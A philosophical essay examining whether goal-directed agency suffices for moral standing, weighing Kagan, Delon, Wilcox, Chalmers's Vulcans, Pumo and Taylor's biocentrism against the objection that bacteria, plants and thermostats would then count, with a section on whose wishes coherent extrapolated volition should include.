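# Does a goal-directed agency criterion for moral standing admit too much?

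## The agency criterion and the objection to it

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas slashing a painting may wrong people, such as its owner, but not the painting itself. Philosophers disagree about what gives the dog moral standing. The most common answer is that it can feel. Another is that it has goals and acts on them. Some philosophers accept the agency criterion, which holds that being a goal-directed agent is sufficient for moral standing, even for a creature that feels nothing. The obvious objection is that bacteria, slime molds, plants and thermostats also pursue goals in some sense, and few people believe that a thermostat has moral standing.

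### Standing, sentience and agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity as having moral standing (also called moral status, considerability or patienthood) when there are moral reasons, for the entity's own sake, to treat it in some ways rather than others. The entity need only matter "to some degree", so the definition determines whether it has standing but not how much it matters. The definition also leaves open which things could have standing, and the entry mentions trees, whole species, ecosystems and even mountains as candidates.

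*Moral status*, a text from Cambridge University Press, restricts moral standing to beings with interests. If a being has an interest in something, things can go well or badly for it. Paintings and cars have no interests, so they have no standing. Rust is bad for a car, but only because somebody wants to drive it. A being has a good of its own when things can go well or badly for it independently of anyone else's purposes. A car has no such good, but it is harder to say whether a bacterium does.

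Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It is narrower than consciousness, since a creature might see colors and hear sounds without any of it feeling good or bad. Most writers base moral standing on sentience rather than consciousness alone because, as *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains, moral claims follow more easily from pleasure and pain than from neutral experience. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) argues for sentience on the grounds that conscious suffering is against the sufferer's interests, and that we owe it to such beings to reduce their suffering where we can.

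That argument is hard to resist, but it shows only that sentience is sufficient for moral standing. Sentientism, the view that all and only sentient beings have moral standing, also requires sentience to be necessary. A defender of the agency criterion can accept that every sentient being has moral standing and hold that some non-sentient beings have it too.

The word "agency" has a loose sense and several stricter ones. In the loose sense, an agent is anything whose behavior is goal-directed, meaning that it tends toward an outcome by adjusting to changed circumstances. A dog that finds the gate shut and goes through a gap in the hedge meets this standard, but a boulder that rolls into a wall and stops does not. The stricter senses require mental states of some kind, though not necessarily conscious ones. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), for instance, describes beings that set and pursue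 their own goals on the basis of their own beliefs and desires.

One reason to want a criterion that bypasses feeling is that feeling is hard to detect. A person in pain can tell us so, and resembles us closely enough that we believe it. With an insect or a computer program, we have neither the report nor the resemblance. Goals look easier to detect, because we can block the creature's path and watch what it does. This reason is weaker than it seems, since the difficulty of measuring feeling is no evidence that goals matter in its place.

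The better reason comes from imagining a being that lacks sentience but argues, keeps its promises and works for decades on a project it chose. Many people feel that wrecking the project for fun would wrong this being, even though it never feels pleasure or distress. The thought also has a respectable history. Kant, whom *Artificial Persons* cites on this point, grounded human dignity in rational autonomy rather than in the capacity to suffer. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* concedes that the agency route to standing is more controversial than the route through consciousness, but calls it rash to dismiss the view entirely.

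### Whose wishes go in

The question of who counts is unusually concrete in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what goal to give an AI far more capable than its builders. Yudkowsky argued that the AI should act on what humankind would want under better conditions than the present ones.

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B, so giving him box A would satisfy his request without helping him. Fred's volition is, roughly, what he would ask for if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone. It aims at what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, and it acts where those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a preference count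 as well as the number of people who hold it, so a mild and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted it to require less agreement to rule something out than to make something specific happen.

Any such procedure needs an extrapolation base, which is the list of beings whose wishes it idealizes and combines. Yudkowsky limited it to the humans now alive, but he did not think this had to be final. The procedure was only a starting point. A vote within it could replace it, and the majority might choose "to extend citizenship to chimpanzees" in a later round.

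Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives three reasons for starting with humans only rather than including other mammals. First, if we ought to care about mammals, our own idealized wishes will include caring about them. If we are mistaken about that, the procedure will correct the mistake, whereas including mammals from the start would make it permanent. Second, idealized animals might have wishes we would regret including, such as a world where animals, raised to godlike power, rule over other suffering animals. Third, other people have not agreed to share control with mammals, so someone who wants animals protected should use some of their own influence to protect them, as anyone with a cause would. Yudkowsky is optimistic about how far that influence would go, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with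 a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

The account admits that the first two replies would equally justify a base containing only the people who built the machine. The argument must therefore rest mostly on the third, which is largely political. Animals do not fund the project and will not get angry if it leaves them out. Infants will not get angry either, but the account includes them, mainly because ignoring powerless living people would be acting like a jerk.

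*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret 2023) proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, including humans, other animals, and any digital minds that come to exist, with future beings added as they come into existence. Moret's main argument is an analogy with a scheme that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the first laboratory to succeed. Men might come to weigh women's interests equally with their own, given ideal conditions for reflection, but we would still reject the scheme because it makes women's prospects depend on whether men do so. Moret thinks animals are in a worse position than the women in this example, given how humans already treat them on factory farms, and that the result could be suffering on an astronomical scale.

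On strange or violent animal wishes, he replies that the wishes of the would-be victims would also be in the base and would weigh heavily against the predators'. Because we could be wrong about who matters, he would admit any entity with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He claims only that there are strong reasons for the wider base, and allows that others could outweigh them, such as the danger of a botched implementation or a backlash from people who want only humans included.

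Much of this disagreement is about the difference between consideration and voice, which are easy to confuse. A being receives consideration when decision-makers take its interests into account, and it has a voice when its own wishes are an input to the decision. A toddler whose parents choose a house near a good park has received consideration but had no voice. Yudkowsky offers animals consideration through human wishes. Moret wants them to have a voice, partly because he thinks they have a democratic claim to one and partly because he does not trust consideration by proxy.

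His distrust is reasonable, but having a say can work out badly for the one who has it. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that the mind of a six-month-old contains no plan to become an adult. Extrapolating the infant strictly from what is in its head might produce some strange super-infant. The infant's protection comes from other people's wishes for it.

A voice in the procedure would consist of wishes, since those are what the procedure takes as input. Moret argues that every sentient being has goals simply because it is sentient, since it at least wants good experiences and wants to be free of bad ones. A being with goals but no feelings would fall outside the group whose wishes he would extrapolate, although it might have something to extrapolate. The agency criterion looks most natural here, because it is unclear why a procedure that works on wishes should require the wisher to feel. But this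 is also where the criterion looks most likely to admit too much. Yudkowsky jokes that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode its waving leaves, and call the result an extrapolated volition, although nothing would have been extrapolated.

The joke relies on a difference between wishing and merely optimizing. An optimizer is any system that reliably moves itself or its surroundings into a small set of states from many starting points. This is a very low bar, which even a marble in a bowl arguably clears. As a working definition, a wish is a state that represents an outcome as something to bring about and that better information could revise.

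### Four simple cases

Many bacteria swim toward food. *Escherichia coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it drifts toward the source.

A slime mold such as *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that creeps over surfaces in search of food. It has no nervous system, but it thickens the tubes that connect good food sources and withdraws from the rest.

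A plant's shoot bends toward light and its roots grow downward. If the pot is laid on its side, the growing shoot curves over the following hours or days until it points up again.

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set point, and switches the heating on or off. When set to 20 °C, it keeps the room near that temperature on both mild and cold days.

The thermostat is the one to understand first, because nothing in it is mysterious. It works by negative feedback: a measurement of the result goes back into the process that produces the result, and the correction runs opposite to the error. Too cold, and heat comes on; too warm, and it goes off. (A typical device might switch on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, so that it does not click back and forth every few seconds.)

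Unlike a timer, a thermostat adjusts the heating when the weather changes. Suppose a heater running continuously can keep a house 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 °C outdoors, a timer that runs the heater half the time keeps the house at an average of 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C, the house with the timer cools to 10 °C, while a thermostat keeps the house at 20 °C by running the heater about 83 percent of the time. At −15 °C, even continuous running warms the house only to 15 °C, so the thermostat's competence has limits, as a dog's does.

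This adjustment meets the definition of goal-directed behavior. Yet no part of the device represents a warm room or predicts the weather. Its mechanism may be as simple as a metal strip that bends as it warms.

### The argument

The objection to the agency criterion then runs as follows.

1. Being a goal-directed agent is sufficient for moral standing.
2. Bacteria and thermostats are goal-directed agents.
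3. Therefore, bacteria and thermostats have moral standing.
4. It is unacceptable to hold that bacteria and thermostats have moral standing.

Step 3 follows from the first two, so anyone who accepts 4 has to give up 1 or 2. The case for 4 rests mostly on what people already believe. They think that killing bacteria by washing one's hands is not seriously wrong, and that a doctor who prescribes antibiotics does not have to weigh the patient's life against the lives of the bacteria. These beliefs support 4 less than they first appear to, because standing requires only that a being count to some degree, and someone could hold both beliefs while granting that each bacterium counts for almost nothing. That reply is harder to make about voice, because a human gut holds far more bacteria than the Earth holds people, and a procedure that gave every goal-pursuer an equal say would in effect be run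 for microbes.

Defenders of the criterion can reject premise 2 by adopting a stronger definition of "agency". In effect, they argue that the objection equivocates on the word, because premise 1 sounds right when one thinks of the promise-keeping planner and premise 2 when one thinks of a heating switch. Biocentrists, who hold that every living thing has standing, reject step 4 for bacteria. They still have to explain why the thermostat is different, and they usually answer that a living thing has a good of its own, while the thermostat's target belongs to whoever set it. Sentientists, in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, reject premise 1. Their view implies that the unfeeling planner has no standing either, however rich its projects.

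Strengthening "agency" is the most tempting of these moves and the easiest to abuse. For example, a rule that only agents with more than one cell have moral standing would exclude the bacterium, the slime mold and the thermostat, but nobody should believe it, because nobody can say why a second cell would matter morally. A stronger notion of agency needs a reason other than the wish to keep bacteria out, one that would persuade someone who had not yet checked which creatures the notion lets in.

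The working definition of a wish does somewhat better in this respect. Extrapolation works by improving someone's information, so it could do nothing with a state that no information could revise, at least where voice is concerned. But the definition does not cleanly exclude simple things. A thermostat mounted above a radiator may read 23 °C in a room that is really at 17 °C, and leave the heating off. Given the true reading, it switches the heating on, much as Fred switches to box B. No reading can change its set point, however, whereas Fred might stop wanting a diamond if he learned enough about diamonds.

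## The case that agency is enough

Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher at Yale, gives the fullest defense of the agency criterion in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). In the opening chapter, he considers what it takes to count morally at all. According to Jeff Sebo's (2019) review, Kagan's answer is that either of two capacities is enough: feeling pleasure and pain, or setting and pursuing goals. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, take him to hold that agency is necessary as well as sufficient.

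Kagan uses "agency" to mean having preferences and acting on them. An agent in this sense need not have free will, understand moral reasons, or reflect on what to do. He keeps the notion broad so that it covers animals as well as people.

### The captive's complaint

Kagan first asks whether conscious experience is enough by itself. He describes a creature whose whole mental life is an occasional experience of blue, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and suspects many people would say that no one could wrong it. To test whether this is only because the creature experiences so little, he offers a second creature, which occasionally feels a mild pain and nothing else. This one does seem to count morally, if only slightly, because hurting it for no reason would wrong it. So a meager mental life doesn't rule out moral standing. If the first creature also wanted its experiences of blue and acted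 to get more of them, many people would be readier to count it, although its experiences would be the same as before.

In Kagan's main example, aliens have captured you for their zoo, but they will listen if you can give them a reason to let you go. He takes the scenario and a sample speech from the animal ethicist Lori Gruen, who wanted readers to imagine a similar speech on behalf of animals. The speech mentions boredom and loneliness, but it is mostly about your plans, the people you want to get back to, and your wish not to be there. Kagan finds it persuasive and points out that little of it depends on your ability to feel.

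The reasoning comes to this:

1. Captivity wrongs you partly because it thwarts what you want and are trying to do, whatever suffering it also causes.
2. A being could want things and act on those wants without feeling anything.
3. So captivity could wrong a being that feels nothing.

For step 2, Kagan relies on a functional account of desire, which identifies a desire by what it does rather than by how it feels. On this account, someone's desire for coffee is whatever inner state makes her go to the kitchen when combined with her belief that there is coffee there. A machine could have a state like that. Anyone who thinks that wanting is partly a sensation will reject this account and therefore step 2.

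Even if both premises are true, step 3 might not follow, because thwarted wants might matter only in creatures that can also feel. Kagan allows that agency might require sentience, or that it might affect only how much a being counts once sentience has given it standing. He therefore considers beings that want things but, by stipulation, feel nothing. One is HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kagan thinks that switching HAL off forever would wrong it. He also imagines robots from another planet who express deep concern for their offspring.

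HAL is a poor example. As an astronaut disconnects it in the film, HAL says that it is afraid and can feel its mind going. A viewer who pities HAL may be responding to that report of fear, which the example needs to leave out. The anxious robot parents have the same problem, and Brouwer and van der Deijl ask whether the robots' behavior simply fools the people it moves. A better test would be a machine that mentions, without any sign of distress, that it is halfway through a proof and would like to finish. People would probably sympathize less with this machine, but they might still feel something for it.

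Sebo also objects more generally to Kagan's method, which relies heavily on reactions to simple invented cases. Sebo thinks bias in favor of our own species distorts those reactions. He directs this objection at Kagan's ranking of people above animals, not at the claim about agency. But HAL speaks fluent English in a calm human voice, so the same bias could easily work in its favor.

### Frustrated aims

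Kagan's examples leave it unclear why having aims should give a being standing. Nicolas Delon, in *Agential value*, a short paper for a 2023 symposium, tries to say why. His argument goes through welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for a being. In slightly simplified form:

1. All and only beings with welfare have moral standing.
2. Some things are good or bad for a being because they advance or thwart its aims, or because they involve exercising its agency.
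3. So an agent has welfare, whether or not it can feel.
4. So an agent has moral standing, whether or not it can feel.

Most sentientists accept premise 1, which links welfare to moral standing. They add that things go well or badly only from some point of view, and that only sentient beings have one. Delon also accepts the link but denies that welfare requires feeling.

Premise 2 contains two claims, one about getting what one aims at and the other about the planning, choosing, exploring and playing that go into getting it. Suppose a friend fills in the rest of a crossword you are halfway through. If all you wanted was a completed grid, you have it, but you may still have lost something because you did not get to solve the puzzle. A being could have aims in some thin sense without doing anything like planning or play, so it matters which claim supports its standing.

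The first claim is plausible. Suppose a woman spends twenty years compiling a dictionary of a dying language, leaves the only copy in a library, and moves abroad. The library burns down, but she never hears about the fire and dies content. Many people think the fire was bad for her because it destroyed what she had worked for. Hedonists must disagree, because they think only pleasure and pain affect welfare. Anyone who thinks the fire was bad for her accepts that frustrating a person's aims can harm her without affecting how she feels.

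The woman could feel, so a sentientist can still say that her aims count only because she had that capacity. But the capacity played no part in the harm, so it is odd to make it a condition of the harm, and the sentientist needs to explain why it is one.

Wilcox (2020) argues similarly in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* that agents have desires, and that how we treat them satisfies some of these desires and frustrates others. If at least some frustration is bad for the agent, its life can go better or worse, and the agent matters morally unless there is a reason to ignore that. Wilcox holds that frustrating a desire harms an agent only if the desire is final, meaning that the agent wants something for its own sake. If you want an umbrella only to keep dry, losing it on a cloudless day does you no harm.

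Wilcox also thinks that agency explains some wrongs better than feeling does. Killing an agent prevents it from doing what it wanted to do. Taking over an agent's decisions can wrong it even if the interference leaves it better off, as when a well-meaning relative runs an adult's life competently but against her will. He argues that, under theories based on sentience, such interference is usually wrong only when it lowers welfare.

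Delon says that his argument is incomplete. He claims that we can conceive of beings without sentience whose lives go well or badly, and that any such beings would have standing. He leaves open whether their mere possibility would show that standing does not fundamentally depend on sentience. He may be too cautious here. If sentience is necessary for standing, then no possible being has standing without it, so one possible counterexample would refute that claim. The harder question is whether the beings we can conceive of are possible. People could conceive of a method for trisecting any angle with ruler and compass, and spent centuries looking for one, but no such method exists.

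### The Vulcans

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a better example than HAL in *Reality+* (2022), which Delon cites. His Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*, are conscious. They think, remember, plan and have projects, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. Chalmers holds that they would have moral standing, and that it would be wrong to torture, kill, kidnap or imprison them.

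Torture is an awkward item on that list because a Vulcan would not suffer from it, so the wrong would have to lie in the damage and the coercion. Killing is a simpler case. If a man shoots a Vulcan astronomer for some trivial gain when she is forty years into a survey of the sky, she does not suffer, and she would have taken no pleasure in finishing the survey. The shooting still seems to be a serious wrong done to her.

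If that is right, sentientism is false, at least on the usual definition of sentience, because the astronomer has standing without having good or bad feelings. This helps defenders of agency, who no longer have to argue against the view that pleasure and suffering are the whole basis of standing.

However, the astronomer is conscious and also has aims, and the verdict might depend on either or both. Kagan's first creature, which sees blue and wants nothing, suggests that consciousness alone is not enough. That doesn't show that aims alone are enough, because standing might require both. Brouwer and van der Deijl hold something like this view. They think the experience of wanting or longing matters morally even when it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and they doubt that wanting matters without the experience. A sentientist who agrees can give the astronomer standing by requiring consciousness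 instead of good or bad feelings, and still exclude every agent that experiences nothing.

The original example cannot decide between these views, because everyone who judged that the astronomer had standing was thinking of someone with an inner life. We would need to consider a Vulcan with the same survey, plans and conversation but no experience at all, and people disagree much more about whether she has standing.

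There is also some doubt about whether Vulcans are possible, because if nothing bothered or pleased the astronomer, she might never be moved to act. On Kagan's account she could be, since a desire is a disposition to act and need not feel like anything. Someone who thinks that feelings move us will find her much harder to imagine. Delon does not need every detail of the example. He thinks it is enough that we can imagine some creature that is conscious in some way but lacks good and bad feelings.

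### What each defender asks of an agent

A bacterium swimming toward food is an agent in the loose sense of the word. Those who defend agency as sufficient for moral standing all require something more. They differ in what they add and in how well they can justify it on grounds other than that it excludes bacteria.

Kagan requires beliefs and desires that jointly produce action. This requirement has a justification besides excluding bacteria. The captive's complaint is that the aliens are thwarting what she wants, and a thing that wants nothing could not have that complaint. But Kagan's standard for wanting is so low that it is hard to say what fails to meet it.

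Delon assumes from the start that merely being alive does not give a thing welfare. This does not rule out the bacterium, because on his premises its case would rest on its pursuit of food, not on its being alive. One of the first readers to comment on his paper asked him what constitutes agency. The paper's examples, such as planning and decision-making, suggest a fairly high bar, and there is some reason for one, since a being that never chooses anything cannot gain much from exercising choice. But this reason supports only the second claim in his premise 2. The first claim mentions aims and sets no bar. His examples also include "exploring", which a slime mold might be doing when it creeps out in several directions.

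Sebo's *Can Animals Share Agency?* (2013) distinguishes propositional agency, which only humans have, from perceptual agency, which humans share with other animals. Propositional agency is roughly acting on judgments that one could put into words, and perceptual agency is roughly acting on how things look, sound or smell. A chess player who sacrifices a bishop for a stated reason is exercising propositional agency, while the same player ducking under a low branch is probably exercising perceptual agency. Sebo's *Agency and Moral Status* (2017) argues that insofar as humans and animals exercise the same kind of agency, they have the same kind of standing. According to Wilcox, Sebo uses this argument to defend rights to life, liberty and property for many animals.

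Sebo's argument rests on an independent principle, that we should treat like cases alike. This implies that if ducking under branches matters in a human, it matters in a deer, but it doesn't settle whether a bacterium's response to a food gradient is a simpler version of the same thing or only resembles it. Wilcox notes that Sebo never explicitly says agency is sufficient for standing, although his arguments seem to support that conclusion.

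Wilcox himself requires intentional action, meaning action for a reason. A reason, in his sense, combines a desire with something like a belief. For example, you go to the bowl because you want an apple and think there are apples in it. The belief-like part could be a cognitive map, an inner representation of where things are, rather than a sentence in the head. Researchers attribute such maps to rats, birds, lizards and fish, among others. The agent also doesn't have to think about its reasons. A driver whose mind is elsewhere can stop at every red light and reach the beach, and we still explain the trip by her desire to go there and her knowledge of the way. If random spasms had moved her hands and feet in exactly the same way, that explanation would not apply, and she would not have made the trip intentionally.

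Wilcox thinks a lily growing toward the light does not meet this standard because nothing motivates it. He again has a good reason, which is that a chocolate cake is neither good nor bad for someone with no desires that bear on it. If a being has no desires, nothing matters to it, and it has no interests for us to respect. But he also says that daffodils and cars cannot be harmed in the relevant way because they have no subjective experience. This is a sentientist argument, so someone who defends the moral standing of unfeeling agents cannot use it.

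Wilcox argues that every agent is sentient and every sentient being is an agent, which he calls the Co-Extension Thesis. He reasons that to act for a reason, an agent must want at least one thing for its own sake, since otherwise it would have no motive to pursue anything as a means. According to a popular family of theories, pleasure comes from satisfying desires of this kind. He concludes that an agent can feel pleasure and is therefore sentient.

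If this is correct, the agency criterion admits nobody whom sentientism leaves out. The objection that it admits too much would then fail, because there could be no unfeeling Vulcans or unfeeling machines with projects. The last step is doubtful, though. Theories that explain pleasure by desire give us reason to think that whoever feels pleasure has desires, but not that whoever has desires feels pleasure. The dictionary-maker shows that a particular desire can be satisfied without pleasure, because if the library had survived, her desire would have remained satisfied without her feeling anything about it. Wilcox grants that a person can have a desire without any feeling at all. His account of intentional action does not depend on the last step, and it may cover beings that feel nothing.

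*Artificial Persons* sets the most demanding criterion. It adopts the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is someone with two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is worth having in life. Rawls took these powers to be necessary and sufficient for full and equal membership of society in matters of justice, and *Artificial Persons* argues that neither requires sentience, though they do require persistence. A language model that runs for a few minutes could conceivably be sentient for that long, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. The paper holds that no current AI system has the two powers.

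Rawls's standard of the two moral powers easily excludes bacteria, although he developed it to describe what people need in order to live together on fair terms. But it is a standard for full membership, and a being can have moral standing without that. A dog has no sense of justice, but it has standing because it can feel. Neither the moral powers nor the capacity to feel would give standing to a robot that had a dog's goals but no feelings. The two moral powers therefore make a strong case for admitting a few very sophisticated agents, but they don't settle how simple an agent can be and still have standing.

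### Chess programs and boxed cells

The most direct answer to the charge that the criterion is absurdly broad comes from Pumo's two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first part follows Kagan and Delon, among others, in arguing that we should care about non-sentient agents for their own sake. The second, *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, raises the objection through two questions. Does repeatedly beating a chess program that assigns a low value to losing amount to torture? And should we fill the universe with trillions of tiny programs that get their reward immediately?

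Pumo's first reply is that an agent benefits from having more agency, meaning more and deeper options, rather than from scoring highly on whatever it is pursuing. Losing a game takes no options away from a chess program, and a tiny program that receives its reward at once has hardly any options to begin with. This reply handles both examples by giving up the simple version of the argument from frustrated aims, which held that being thwarted itself harms the agent.

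In the second reply, Pumo denies that agency simply adds up. If it did, a person's cells, each kept alive in its own box with a simulated environment offering every choice it can handle, might together contain more agency than the person did. A universe full of such boxes would then be better than one full of people. Pumo argues instead that agency grows with the connections between parts, and that adding isolated boxes only pushes the total toward a ceiling below even the agency of a plant. To illustrate, if the first box contributed one unit and each later box contributed half as much as the one before, the total would never reach two units, however many boxes were added.

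Copies also count for less. Pumo thinks this explains why we give bacteria on Earth little priority but take care not to contaminate other planets, where any microbes might be unique.

These replies would keep the bacteria in a person's gut from outweighing the person. They do not deny that a bacterium has standing, so they answer only the objection that bacteria would count for too much. They also have an ugly consequence for people. Pumo accepts that infinitely many humans, each alone in a separate world, would not add up to a humanity. If value levels off in this way, saving the millionth isolated human achieves almost nothing, though she has as much to lose as the first. The discount for copies has a similar effect, because it makes how much someone matters depend on how replaceable she is. That may be a reasonable way to value parts of a system, but moral standing means counting for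 one's own sake.

Pumo's last example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything, including us, into paperclips. It may be a far more capable agent than any human. Pumo gives its goal negative value, however strongly it wants the paperclips, because achieving the goal would destroy everyone else's agency. Most people would agree that we should stop it, but this doesn't require denying it moral standing, since a being can have standing and still be outweighed when its interests conflict with everyone else's. The series carries a warning that it is extremely speculative, and its claim that agency has an upper limit most needs an argument.

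### Any aim at all

Suppose someone props a window open in January. The thermostat keeps the heater running, but the room stays at 14 °C. If the thermostat aims at 20 °C, the open window frustrates its aim. If frustrated aims are bad for whatever has them, the window is bad for the thermostat. The thermostat then has welfare, and with it moral standing, and nothing in the argument from frustrated aims, as it stands, rules this out.

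Brouwer and van der Deijl use thermostats and moss to challenge Kagan's view. A thermostat's sensor reading represents the temperature, and the device acts on it. They quote Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, who was willing to say that a thermostat has a rudimentary desire and acts on it when it believes that the desire is unfulfilled. They add that moss grows away from the sun. Kagan denies plants standing because they do not care what happens to them. But if caring is only a disposition to act, it is not clear why moss does not care a little. If caring is a feeling, agents without feelings do not care either, and Kagan would have to deny them standing too.

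In correspondence with Brouwer and van der Deijl, Kagan suggested that having beliefs and desires might require a certain complexity in both how a system represents things and how it deals with varying circumstances. By this standard, HAL would have beliefs and desires, but thermostats and plants would not. Brouwer and van der Deijl are not convinced that anyone can draw such a line in a principled way.

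Their doubt is justified if complexity is meant to matter in itself. An oil refinery's control system may run thousands of feedback loops and cope with a huge range of conditions, which makes it far more complex than a thermostat. Yet shutting it down does not seem to wrong it any more than turning off the heating wrongs the thermostat.

Kagan's suggestion is more plausible as a claim about what desires are. Perhaps a state is a desire only if it interacts with a rich enough set of other states, in which case the thermostat has no desire that the open window could frustrate. The threshold would then rest on Wilcox's claim that nothing matters to a being without desires. Defenders of the criterion would still have to say which features turn a set point into a desire (the ability to learn is one candidate) and why thwarting a state that just falls short of having them harms no one.

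## The case for including every living goal-seeker

Biocentrists think that bacteria and oaks have moral standing without desiring anything, so they do not have to say when a set point becomes a desire. They do, however, have difficulty explaining why a thermostat has no moral standing.

### Taylor's argument

The best-known defense of this position is *Respect for Nature* (1986) by Paul Taylor, a philosopher at Brooklyn College. Taylor called every organism a "teleological (goal-directed) centre of life", meaning that its parts and processes work together to keep it alive and let it grow and reproduce. Conditions can therefore help or hinder it, whatever anyone else wants. For example, acid is bad for a bacterium even if nobody knows the bacterium exists.

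In outline, he argues:

1. Every organism is a center of goal-directed activity.
2. So every organism has a good of its own.
3. Anyone who sees organisms this way, and accepts three further beliefs about nature, has reason to respect each organism for its own sake.
4. So every organism has moral standing.

The further beliefs are that humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other living things, that the members of this community depend on one another, and that humans are not superior to the rest. In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981), Taylor says that the beliefs support the attitude of respect and make it appropriate. He does not claim that steps 1 and 2 prove step 4. He needs the weaker claim because someone could agree that acid is bad for a bacterium and still ask why she should care.

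Taylor's denial of human superiority also makes his position more extreme than it had to be. According to the teaching outline *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, he thinks all organisms, including humans, have equal inherent worth. In his view, species and ecosystems have no inherent worth of their own because only individuals are alive.

Sentientists reject step 2. Most of them think nothing can be in a being's interest unless the being can take an interest in something. Biocentrists reply that something can be in a being's interest without the being taking an interest in it. For example, a man who has never heard of his pancreas still has an interest in its working properly. But a sentientist can explain this example too, because a failing pancreas will make the man ill and may cut short a life he enjoys.

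In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer objects that talk of plants pursuing their own good is metaphorical, because plants are not conscious and do nothing intentionally. He argues that we might as well say a guided missile's good is to blow itself up along with its target.

A missile is in some ways a better example than a thermostat because it follows its target, turning when the aircraft turns. If goal-directed activity is enough for having a good, then a direct hit is the best thing that can happen to the missile. That is absurd, so Taylor needs to identify a relevant difference between the missile and the bacterium.

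Organisms designed by people make any such difference easier to test. Basl says in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that they force us to reconsider a "central dogma of environmental ethics", that organisms have interests of their own and artifacts do not.

Suppose a laboratory wants bacteria that can find spilled solvent. It gives ordinary *E. coli* a new receptor that makes them swim toward the solvent as their ancestors swam toward food. For a hundred generations it keeps only the cells that reach the solvent most reliably. The cells cannot digest the solvent, and a strong dose dissolves their membranes. Otherwise they are normal bacteria that absorb sugar, repair themselves and divide. This strain is about as close to a missile as a living thing can get, because people made it seek a target that can destroy it.

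### Borrowed goals

Taylor answered that a machine's goals are derivative, while a living thing's goals are original. *What am I for?* draws the same distinction between a heat-seeking missile, whose purpose comes from its designer, and an organism, whose purpose is intrinsic.

Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, consider whether "derivative" could mean that someone made the thing in order to use it. Organisms bred for human use can still be harmed, though. Breaking the legs of a dog bred to herd sheep is bad for the dog, and alkaline soil harms blueberry bushes bred for tastier fruit.

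It might instead mean that we cannot explain the thing's goals without mentioning someone else's intentions. Basl and Sandler imagine parents who use genes and upbringing to predispose their child toward music. If she grows up longing to be a musician, the goal is hers, even though her parents' intentions explain why she has it.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, rely on a distinction much like Taylor's. They count a bacterium as a basic agent because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive, and they deny that current AI systems are agents because people programmed their objectives. The solvent-seekers are awkward for them. People programmed their target, yet they adjust their course just as wild bacteria do, and no wild bacterium picked its own target either. (Formosa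 and his colleagues would not give either strain moral standing, since they think that requires consciousness.)

In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi gives a better account of borrowed goals by asking what makes something a goal at all, rather than where it came from. A car carries passengers, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying passengers is its function, because people want cars to do that. Without people, nothing about the car would make carrying passengers its purpose and noise a side effect. A heart likewise pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, and we call pumping its function because pumping serves the animal.

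Moosavi concludes that every function needs a beneficiary. A missile's guidance system benefits whoever fired the missile. But some functions of an organism's parts benefit nobody outside it, so they must benefit the organism itself, and it can benefit only if it has a good of its own.

This works well for organisms that people have altered. Moosavi's example is the Merino sheep, which breeders developed for its long wool. The wool serves the breeders, but the sheep's heart and legs still serve the sheep. Similarly, the solvent-seekers' new receptor serves the laboratory, while the machinery that repairs their membranes serves the cells. It seems right to conclude that each cell has a good of its own, which doesn't include reaching the solvent.

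However, a sentientist can reject this argument because it assumes a beneficiary from the start. Singer could say that a dog benefits from its heart, but nobody benefits when a bacterium repairs its membrane. He could add that when biologists speak of the repair machinery's "function", they mean only that similar machinery helped the cell's ancestors leave descendants. Moosavi denies that the argument is circular, arguing that philosophers of biology have reasons unrelated to plant ethics for connecting functions with benefits. But many philosophers of biology reject the connection, and Moosavi accepts that the argument fails if they are right.

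The argument also changes what it means to have a goal. Suppose the government that fired the missile collapses while the missile is in the air. Nobody wants the aircraft destroyed anymore, but the missile still turns when the aircraft turns. It remains goal-directed in the ordinary sense, but it no longer has an outcome it is *supposed* to reach. If only goals that a thing is supposed to reach matter, then we can't learn whether it has any by watching how it behaves.

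### Selected goals

Evolution might give organisms purposes without any assumption about who benefits. Flowers produce nectar because it attracted pollinators to their ancestors, which helped those ancestors leave more descendants. In that sense, the nectar is there to attract pollinators. Basl and Sandler use this kind of history to ground an organism's goals, and they count whatever promotes those goals as good for the organism. The account is attractive because it doesn't require guessing what a flower would like. It also doesn't give rivers the goal of reaching the sea, since no process of selection kept rivers because they reached it.

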